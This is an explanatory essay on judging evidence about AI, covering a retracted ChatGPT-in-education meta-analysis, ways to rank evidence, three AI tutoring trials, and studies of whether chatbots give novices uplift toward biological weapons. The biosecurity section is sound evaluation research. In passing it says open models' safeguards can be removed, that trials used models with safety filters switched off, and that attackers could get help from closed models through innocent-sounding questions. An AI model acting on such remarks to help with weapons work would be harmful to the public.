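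Wang and Fan concluded that "governments could introduce policies to promote the integration of ChatGPT into education", as quoted in GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, said in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) that the paper had almost 400,000 views within a month. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026). Human Progress' *ChatGPT's Great Effect on Students' Learning Performance* repeated all three effect sizes without caveats and credited them to "Nature", a different and far more selective journal.

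No government seems to have based a policy on the paper, but people who advise teachers have used similar meta-analyses. Australian Catholic University's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance page, relies on "five high-quality meta-analyses", one of which found "very large effects". University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning* recommends making ChatGPT part of regular classroom practice, based on a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues that found a gain of 0.70 standard deviations. That meta-analysis, which has not been retracted, includes 31 of the 51 studies in Wang and Fan's paper.

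Critics objected to Wang and Fan's paper almost immediately. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Wang and Fan hadn't assessed the studies' quality and that in 33 of them fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway, reported "numerous data extraction errors", meaning that Wang and Fan had taken wrong figures from the original studies. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic had also compared the paper's headline figure of 0.867 with its forest plot, a chart of every study's result and the average. The plot implied an effect closer to 0.5, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

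The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without listing them. Wang and Fan hadn't answered its letters about the retraction.

### What the 51 studies compared

Correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed the paper. Lawson and colleagues found that four of the 51 articles should not have been included. One duplicated another, one had already been retracted, one was itself a meta-analysis, and one didn't compare a ChatGPT group with a control group. They also excluded two articles because the students in them never used ChatGPT themselves, which left 45 articles with 46 comparisons.

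For each comparison, they checked whether both groups had similar teaching methods, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. Suppose one class solves problems with ChatGPT's help while another gets no help. The first class may learn more simply because it had help, and a teacher or a textbook might have done just as well. Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly passed all three checks. Seventeen clearly failed at least one, and the other 26 were reported in too little detail to judge.

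The outcome measures were also a problem. Ten comparisons used indirect measures of learning, such as motivation questionnaires. In eight others, students in the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis includes a translation study of this kind, in which one group translated a text with ChatGPT and the other did it by hand. Such tests measure what ChatGPT can do rather than what students have learned. OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) also warns that students who hand tasks over to AI may perform better without learning more.

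That leaves 28 comparisons with a real test of learning. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18 of them, but only two of those 18 were clearly fair.

Even a set of fair studies can mislead if disappointing results stay unpublished. Statisticians look for signs of this publication bias, such as small studies that report suspiciously large effects. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzed Wang and Fan's data and found that, after correcting for the bias, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. František Bartoš and colleagues did the same for the whole field in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, using 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. The average effect fell to 0.196 SD, about a third of its original size. That figure is rough because such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished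 studies. None of this is evidence that ChatGPT harms learning, and Bartoš and colleagues think a benefit is plausible.

In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education, Williamson blames "fast science" and describes the whole evidence base as contaminated. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, accepts much of this but replies that education researchers were producing weak meta-analyses long before ChatGPT. He is probably right, in which case waiting for the excitement about AI to die down won't solve the problem.

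### How an average can be precise and meaningless

Three hypothetical studies show what goes wrong when researchers combine unlike results. Each has 400 students, half of whom use ChatGPT, so each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.1 standard deviations.

| Study | Use of ChatGPT | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Available while students write the test essay | Essay marks | +1.2 |
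| B | For algebra homework, but not in the exam | Exam marks | −0.3 |
| C | As a partner for discussions | Questionnaire about confidence | +0.6 |

The average is 0.5. If the analysts assume that all three studies estimate one common effect, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.61, narrower than the interval for any single study. The only study that tested what students could do without ChatGPT found that they had got worse, yet a minister could use the average to announce that ChatGPT raises learning by half a standard deviation, give or take a tenth.

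Heterogeneity is variation between studies' true effects, beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is I-squared (I²), which starts from a sum called Q. For each study, analysts take the distance from the average, divide it by the standard error and square the result. Study A is 0.7 above the average, or seven standard errors, and contributes 49. B contributes 64 and C contributes 1, so Q is 114. If the three studies differed only by chance, Q would be about 2, the number of studies minus one. I² is the share of Q above that level:

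I² = (114 − 2) / 114 = 98%

So nearly all the variation between these studies reflects real differences in what they measured.

Analysts can allow for this with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. The interval for the three studies then widens to between −0.35 and 1.35, which reflects the uncertainty much better. But the interval narrows again as studies accumulate. With ten studies like A, ten like B and ten like C, it would run from 0.28 to 0.72, and the average would still combine essay marks, algebra and confidence.

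I² can also mislead on its own. Three very large studies that found effects of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, each with a standard error of 0.01, would have an I² of 96%, although 0.5 would summarize them well. And if three studies all found a gain of 0.8 but let students use ChatGPT during the test, I² would be zero even though none of them had measured learning.

A prediction interval is often more useful to a school, because it estimates where the effect in a new setting is likely to fall. For AI and learning, Bartoš and colleagues put it at −1.521 to 1.908 SD. That range runs from very large harm to very large benefit, so the small positive average barely helps a school decide whether to buy a particular product.

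It can be reasonable to combine different studies. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), a defense of a meta-analysis on another subject, calls decisions about what to combine "the bread and butter of meta-analysis". No two classrooms are alike, so a meta-analyst who insisted on identical studies would have nothing to combine. But the studies should help answer a question somebody has. Studies A, B and C could all help show whether ChatGPT changes anything that researchers in schools measure, which no education minister needs to know.

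### Four ways to rank evidence

The best-known evidence hierarchy is the pyramid used in medicine. Expert opinion and reports on single patients form the base. Studies that observe groups of people without assigning treatments rank above them, followed by randomized trials, with systematic reviews (structured searches for all the studies on a question) and meta-analyses at the top. This order makes sense, all else being equal, because random assignment removes many rival explanations and several good trials provide better evidence than one. But weak studies make a meta-analysis unreliable, and the analysts can also copy numbers wrongly. Wang and Fan's paper was a meta-analysis, so it belonged at the top of the pyramid, and a reader who looked only at the type of study would have trusted it over any single trial.

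The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale rates individual studies instead. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman and his colleagues developed it for a 1997 report to the US Congress on crime prevention. A simple correlation gets level 1, and a before-and-after comparison without a proper control group gets level 2. Level 3 requires a comparable control group, level 4 requires many units and statistical control for other differences, and level 5 requires random assignment. Sherman's team said a program "works" only if at least two studies at level 3 or above found a significant benefit and most of the other evidence agreed. The scale would have separated the randomized trials among the 51 studies from the rest. But a trial that randomly assigned students could reach level 5 even if it let one group use ChatGPT during the test.

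US education law has its own evidence hierarchy. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, a program has "strong" evidence if at least one well-designed, well-run experiment found a significant positive effect. "Moderate" evidence requires a quasi-experiment, and "promising" evidence requires a correlational study that adjusts for differences between the groups. A fourth tier accepts a research-based rationale if someone is studying the program's effects. Some federal money for struggling schools can go only to programs in the first three tiers. The law sets no minimum effect size, and one positive trial can put a program in the top tier even if several others found no effect.

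These rankings are crude, but they can identify weak claims. The evidence that educational technology companies offer has ranged from customer endorsements to academic evaluations, as BERA's *Are EdTech companies the casualties or winners of educational evidence wars* notes, and any of the rankings would place the evaluations higher. Third Way's *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education*, a think-tank memo, mentions a private school where computer-based mornings may have sped up students' progress 2.6 times. The memo concedes that the result "cannot be generalized" but adds that it is worth taking seriously. All of the rankings would place this result low, because families who choose a private school may differ from other families in many ways. The rankings don't always match, though. According to On Think Tanks' *Using evidence in education*, leading collections of education research use such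 different criteria that they can give schools conflicting advice.

GRADE, which health organizations around the world use, is more flexible. It rates all the evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then move the rating down for any of five reasons, and Wang and Fan's evidence on learning performance would have been in trouble on at least four:

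- **Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies. Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly gave both groups similar teaching, practice and time.
- **Inconsistency** means that results differ widely for no known reason. Of the 28 comparisons with a real test of learning, 18 favored ChatGPT, six found no significant difference and one favored the control group.
- **Indirectness** is a mismatch between the studies and the question, for example when researchers measure motivation or let students use ChatGPT in the test.
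- **Imprecision** means that the confidence interval is too wide to support a decision. With 51 studies, this was probably the least of the problems.
- **Publication bias** is the one that the reanalysis of Wang and Fan's data found.

Raters can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if more of the treatment produces more of the effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

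This method would have given the paper's evidence a rating of "very low." GRADE avoids the pyramid's mistake by treating a meta-analysis as a summary of the studies that raters assess, with no rank of its own. Raters do have to use judgment, and two panels may disagree, but each has to give its reasons, so outsiders can see where they differ. However, GRADE doesn't require anyone to redo the analysts' arithmetic, and a panel that trusted the 0.867 would have attached a sensible rating to the wrong number. No ranking can replace checking the paper's figures, which is how Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found the errors.

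### Objections to ranking by design

Some philosophers of science think evidence hierarchies give too much weight to study design. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause usually takes both evidence that the outcome changes with the supposed cause and evidence that some mechanism connects them. Hierarchies tend to put studies of mechanisms near the bottom, yet these can be what a school needs. If students score higher with a chatbot, the gain should persist in an exam without it if the chatbot explains their mistakes, but will vanish if it writes their answers. Reading a few hundred chat transcripts could help show which is happening, even without a control group.

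Defenders of hierarchies, such as the philosopher Jeremy Howick, reply that plausible mechanisms have often misled people. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a large randomized trial found that they increased deaths. An AI tutor could just as plausibly help students because it never loses patience or harm them because it does their thinking for them. Only a comparison can show which effect is larger, so transcripts work better alongside a trial than in place of one.

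The other main objection is that a result may not transfer to new settings. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give the example of class sizes in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young children to small or regular classes, and those in small classes learned more. California then cut class sizes across the state in 1996, with disappointing results. It suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, and many of the new teachers had little training. The Tennessee trial was sound, but the gains depended on conditions that California didn't have.

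This is a good argument against treating a top rating as a recommendation, but a weak one against randomized trials, because an observational study from Tennessee would have transferred no better. GRADE covers the problem under indirectness, but somebody has to know the new setting well enough to spot the mismatch. Schneider, Slanickova and colleagues report in *Revisiting the base in evidence-based policy* that supporters of evidence-based policy have disagreed about whether local communities' knowledge should count as evidence. It surely should when the question is whether a result will transfer, since a principal who knows that half the school's tablets are broken has information that no trial elsewhere can provide.

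### Rating three trials of AI in teaching

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 gave much better evidence than most of the 51 studies. All three found gains, but the gains differed greatly in size.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons, for about eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Classes with the tutor gained 0.258 SD more than the others (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Students who were already good at mathematics benefited more.

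Google and Fab AI, a group that works on technology for schools, equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. This implies that students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, so even a modest improvement looks large when expressed as years of schooling.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the two-year Tennessee trial, which randomly assigned students in 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, designed to coach students rather than give them answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same as in earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Students seldom used the tutor. "Engagement was thin", the researchers wrote, according to LA School Report, which also describes another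 AI tutoring program whose students averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested uses of AI designed by instructors. Students in these classes gained 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) compared with control classes, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams.

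If we use 0.07 SD for Tennessee, the simple average of the three results is 0.22 SD. That average doesn't match any of the three programs' results, and the Tennessee students gained only about a third as much. A GRADE-style rating starts with a question, which here is whether teaching with AI raises students' achievement compared with normal teaching.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | High | All three trials are randomized |
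| Risk of bias | None | Blind scoring in Sierra Leone and mostly supervised exams at the universities make inflated marks less likely |
| Inconsistency | None | All three trials found gains, and Tennessee's 0.07 lies inside the other two confidence intervals |
| Indirectness | Down one | The products, ages and countries differ from those most schools would be deciding about |
| Imprecision | Down one | The intervals for Sierra Leone and the universities run from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation or more |
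| Publication bias | None | Three trials are too few to show a pattern |
| **Result** | **Low** | The true effect may be very different from any average |

Another rater might reasonably decide not to lower the rating for imprecision, since all three trials found a gain, and rate the evidence moderate. A high rating would be hard to justify because the trials tested such different uses of AI.

The rating improves if the question is narrower. Suppose Sierra Leone's education ministry wants to know whether teacher-led Gemini lessons would raise mathematics scores in similar schools over one term. Indirectness no longer matters much, because the trial took place in the right country. The interval is still wide, running from a gain of 0.03, which would hardly be worth the cost of the tablets, to one of 0.49, which would be extraordinary, so the evidence drops one level to moderate. A stricter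 rater would take off another level because the trial had someone at every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems, which a national program might not pay for.

For a Tennessee school district, there is fairly good evidence that Khan Academy with Khanmigo produces a small gain in remedial sessions. Evidence that the AI tutor contributes to that gain is weaker, because students received it together with the website. Lawson and colleagues found the same problem in the ChatGPT studies.

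Both trials also produced a larger estimate that is easy to misuse. Google and Fab AI estimate a gain of 0.380 SD for students who completed 12 hours with Gemini, and the Tennessee analysis implies 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy founder Sal Khan wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 was the number he wanted "to anchor on". It is a legitimate estimate of the product's effect when students use it. But buying access doesn't guarantee that students will participate, so a school district should expect a gain closer to the smaller estimate unless it can get students to use the tutor more.

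Some US states paid for AI tutoring before these results existed. According to K-12 Dive, Iowa's education department started a $3 million reading project in 2024, and Indiana supported tutoring at 112 schools, which used it less than they had requested. A low rating for the evidence wouldn't necessarily have made these projects a mistake. GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the recommendation, which also depends on costs, possible harms and what people value. When the evidence is weak, a cheap pilot that a state can cancel makes more sense than a ten-year contract.

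Williamson worries that technology companies will become the main source of trusted evidence in education. Google has an interest in the Sierra Leone result, and the researchers preregistered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, which lists its data as not available to the public. Access to data matters because outsiders could expose Wang and Fan's errors only by checking their numbers against published studies. Still, few of the academic studies that Wang and Fan combined seem to have been as careful as the Google trial. That trial also took only about seven months from the first lesson to the report, so careful studies of AI in schools can be done quickly.

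Gains were larger in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, where teachers designed how students would use the AI, than in Tennessee. With only three trials, this pattern could easily be a coincidence rather than an effect of the teachers' involvement. To test whether the teacher's role matters, a trial could give every class the same AI tutor and randomly vary that role.

### Adapting GRADE to models that keep changing

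Most of GRADE works for AI without changes. Its five reasons for lowering a rating describe the problems in the ChatGPT studies well. Rating each outcome separately is also useful, because the same tool can improve homework and make exam results worse.

Indirectness is difficult to judge for AI. A drug is the same chemical ten years after its trial, but Google replaced the Gemini model in Sierra Leone after six weeks, while the trial was still running. Strictly speaking, no school can buy the tutor that the researchers tested. If raters lowered the rating by one level every time a company released a new model, nearly all the evidence on AI would soon be rated low or very low, and readers could no longer use the ratings to tell a careful trial from a bad one.

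It would be more sensible to lower the rating only when there is reason to think the new model would change the result. In Tennessee, the main problem was that students didn't ask the tutor for help. A more capable model that also only responds to questions would probably go unused too, so that finding may last for years. The Sierra Leone result depends more on the quality of the explanations and could become outdated sooner. Newer models won't always help students more, because students who let a tutor do their work could learn even less with a more capable one.

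Raters should also be slower to raise a rating for a large effect in studies of AI and learning than in medicine, where a huge effect is often hard to explain by bias alone. A large effect on learning may just mean that students had the chatbot with them during the test, so raters need to rule that out first.

Each rating should state the model, the date and when the next review is due. One way to keep ratings current is a living meta-analysis, which researchers update on a schedule. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics. The search for its first version finished in December 2025, and the next was planned for February. Even with frequent updates, the average will still include results from old models unless the analysts report each generation separately.

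*StudentBench* (2026) builds the updates into the experiment. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. So far, AI and human tutoring have produced equal gains on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Because the study keeps its no-tutoring group, each new model gets a proper comparison within months. The design is well suited to showing whether a model can teach willing students, but it doesn't show whether a class of 13-year-olds in remedial mathematics will use it.

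## AI and biological weapons: from an exercise without a control group to a preregistered trial

In 2023, people warning that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon relied heavily on an exercise that, unlike StudentBench, had no control group. By 2026, researchers had run a randomized trial in a real laboratory. The trial was a far better study, but its result is easy to misread because only nine of its 153 participants completed the main tasks.

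### The citations behind a policy paper

Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first. Biological weapons were one of its main reasons. Later that year, a pseudonymous critic looked up every source on that danger they could find in the paper.

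The critic asked whether a chatbot gave people anything they couldn't get from a search engine or a textbook, and whether people were stopped from making a weapon by missing information or by a lack of materials, equipment and skill. In the critic's view, no source offered good evidence on either question. Some sources described what AI could do in chemistry without comparing it with other tools. Others were statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models for dangerous biological information, but it published only its conclusions.

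Most of the rest led back to one exercise, which Emily Soice and colleagues described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The policy paper cited it twice, and two of the paper's other sources each cited it at least once, so a reader counting footnotes would have mistaken one piece of evidence for several.

Soice and colleagues asked students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone could cause a pandemic. No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine. Suppose 12 of 20 students find a worrying piece of information with a chatbot. The chatbot has made almost no difference if 11 of 20 would have found it with a search engine, but a large difference if only two would have. The exercise couldn't distinguish these cases, so the students' success would have looked alarming however easy the information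 was to find elsewhere.

A follow-up study in October 2023 also lacked an internet-only group. One of its authors replied to the critic that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had considered and rejected one. The author agreed that the paper didn't show that existing open models significantly raised the risk, but stood by its main argument, which was about future models. A language model can act as a cheap expert tutor, so it may help people even when every fact is already public. The author also asked whether people confident that AI wouldn't help with weapons would bet that it would have almost no effect on drug research.

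That argument is reasonable, and some later experiments support it, but neither exercise tested it. The critic replied that a would-be attacker could also ask a closed model innocent-sounding questions, so restricting open models might achieve little.

Other readers objected that a lack of evidence about current models doesn't show that future models will be safe. They were right, and the policy paper had said in a footnote that it wasn't calling existing models too risky. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has looked properly, and in 2023 hardly anyone had published a controlled comparison. Some biosecurity researchers also say they have evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The critic replied that people who want a law based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence they do show.

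The critic also noted that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of the research in the chain of citations. Readers pointed out that it had also funded work that played down AI's contribution to biological risk. The missing control group was a serious flaw regardless of who funded the research.

### A trial with 153 novices

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. The largest public one in a biology laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

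The trial randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a control group. Both groups could use the internet, but only the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received training in the laboratory work. This design addressed both of the critic's tests by measuring what people could do without AI and whether better information was enough for them to complete the laboratory work.

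The researchers registered the trial on AsPredicted, an online registry, before participants began. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They chose a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that AI helps. They registered a detailed analysis plan separately, after the trial started but before anyone analyzing the results knew who had used AI. The staff who scored the samples also didn't know who had used it.

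The researchers changed some of the plan. Because few people succeeded, they replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to small counts. After the laboratory work had ended, they also lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants only small amounts of material. They disclosed this change and made it before they knew which samples came from the AI group. Had they known, they could have chosen a mark that favored one group.

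The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Four finishers against five

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

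A result is conventionally "significant" if it would occur less than 5% of the time when AI makes no difference. With five finishers in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. With 12 finishers, the AI group's success rate would have been well over double the control group's, but the researchers would still have had to report "no significant difference".

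The problem was low statistical power, the chance that a study will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both guesses were far too high, and only 6.6% of the control group finished. At that rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. Detecting that effect with 90% power would have taken roughly 450 people in each group.

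The trial is much more informative about the difference in percentage points. AI's effect was −1.4 points, and an approximate confidence interval from the published counts runs from −10 to +7, which excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. So the trial contradicts the claim that mid-2025 AI enabled many more novices to do this work in eight weeks, but it doesn't support the claim that AI gave them no help. A lawmaker who reads a headline about "no significant difference" could conclude that AI gave no help, when the researchers tested only whether they could detect a benefit.

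A safety claim needs a different test, in which researchers set the largest tolerable effect in advance and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. The Swedish breast-screening trial used this approach to show that AI support was "non-inferior". If the limit for the biological weapons trial were a doubling of novices' success rate, that trial would fail to establish safety, because its interval extends to 2.62 times. If the limit were a gain of ten percentage points, it would pass, at least for the tasks and models tested.

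### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often than the control group at four of the five tasks. In growing cells, one of the four, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The ratio is 1.25, with an approximate interval of 0.97 to 1.60. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

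Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success at growing cells was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people chose whether to keep attending, so those who remained in the two groups may have differed by more than chance. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and a two-sided test, which also allows for AI hindering people, would have put the result right at the usual cut-off for significance.

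After seeing that few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model to learn more from the limited data. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model uses results from all five tasks to estimate the effect on each, which is reasonable if AI helps with them in similar ways. But the AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, because the AI models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials.

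Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these aren't 21 separate confirmations. Still, the pattern fits a modest benefit that rarely got people to the end.

The participants may not have used the models well. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them. Real attackers might have longer to practice with the models, but they would have to find a laboratory and the right supplies, which the trial provided. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case.

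### Results from other models and tasks

An informal literature review in 2026 counted 11 controlled trials of AI's effect on people doing biology, nearly all of them with written or computer-based tasks. The early trials found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes a test by OpenAI in which 100 people worked on questions about creating biological threats. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, but the difference wasn't significant. RAND, a research organization, found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Its participants used public versions of two models, which sometimes refused to answer, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their capabilities. OpenAI's participants used a research version with fewer restrictions.

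Trials with newer models have found larger effects on computer-based work. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on eight sets of biology tasks (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. That point is fair but not very reassuring, because novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The novices did worse than the AI models alone, which suggests that they often failed to use good answers.

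Anthropic's trials with biologists had similar results. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled scores on a written virology task among people with PhD-level training. In 2026, biologists with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

These trials differ in their participants, tasks and scoring as well as in their models, so comparing them by date can't show how much of the increase comes from better AI. The clearest pattern is the difference between computer work and laboratory work, but the review includes only two laboratory trials. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, one had ten participants, and neither tested experienced biologists, who may be closer to being able to do harm and better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

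Studies can be larger when participants don't need a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a 527-team study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The study's organizers invited more than 7,000 people.

### How preregistration works

A researcher who preregisters a study files the plan with a registry before collecting the data, then carries out the planned analysis and reports any changes. If the researcher makes the plan public, anyone can compare it with the paper.

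Without such a plan, a researcher can easily get a significant result by chance. Suppose a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes, and AI has no effect on any of them. Each has a 5% chance of appearing significant, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researcher reports only that one, the experiment will look successful. This can happen without dishonesty, because it's easy to decide afterward that the significant outcome was the most interesting one all along.

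In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues could have counted only the people who attended regularly and only the task of growing cells, and announced that AI significantly raised novices' success at a laboratory task by 28%. They put the smaller result first because they had named a different main outcome in advance. The paper still reports the 28%, which readers can treat as a reason for another trial.

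A registered report goes further by bringing in a journal before the study begins:

1. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. The journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers collect the data and write up what they found.
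5. Reviewers check the paper against the plan and ask whether the conclusions follow.

A reviewer at the second step would probably have asked Soice and colleagues for an internet-only group. Ordinary peer review happens after the study, when a reviewer can point out a missing control group but the researchers may be unable to add one.

| Problem | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
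| Researchers change the main outcome after seeing the data | Readers can spot the change | Reviewers check for it |
| Researchers leave out disappointing outcomes | Readers can spot the gap | Reviewers check for it |
| A journal rejects a study because it found nothing | A public record shows that someone planned the study | The journal has already agreed to publish |
| The study has no suitable control group | No protection | Reviewers can ask for one in time |
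| The AI model is out of date when results appear | No protection | Review of the plan may add to the delay |

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, only two of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first and the later treatments may have been less effective. But freedom to choose outcomes very likely contributed to the earlier success rate.

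In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a 96% success rate means that psychologists either predict results very well or leave many failed predictions unpublished.

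Registration works much less well when nobody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared them for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies serious enough to require a correction letter in 58. On average, each paper added about five outcomes without disclosing that they weren't in the original plan. The journals had endorsed rules against this. A lawmaker's adviser who sees "preregistered" in an abstract should therefore open the registration, find the main outcome and look for it in the results. This takes a few minutes if the plan is clear, but if the plan lists only "performance" as the outcome, almost any result will match.

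Preregistration can't rule out fraud either. Toner-Rodgers could have registered a detailed plan for his materials-science trial, and readers still couldn't have told from it whether the company existed. Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad design in an honest study. If Soice and colleagues had preregistered their exercise without a control group, it still couldn't have answered the question.

Researchers should still be free to look beyond their planned analyses and to keep what they find, as long as the paper labels it as exploratory. The novice trial's step-by-step analysis is useful because hardly anyone finished, which the researchers hadn't expected.

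### Changing models, contaminated controls and secrecy

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Two of the novice trial's authors helped write the paper, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong in uplift studies than of how often problems occur.

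An AI company can change its model during a trial, as Google did in Sierra Leone, and it may not tell the researchers. One interviewee found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept. If all participants get the update at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a mixture of two models. If they get it at different times, participants in the same group effectively receive different treatments. The interviewees suggested that companies keep a fixed version available until a study ends.

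Hong and colleagues instead gave their AI group new models as they came out, so their trial measures the effect of having the best models available that summer. This is closer to real life, but it makes it harder to tell which model produced the result. According to METR's post, four new leading models came out during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organize and carry out. The post proposes running trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. It also calls for companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows that safeguards are needed. The drawbacks of that approach are part of the debate over how much evidence a rule should require.

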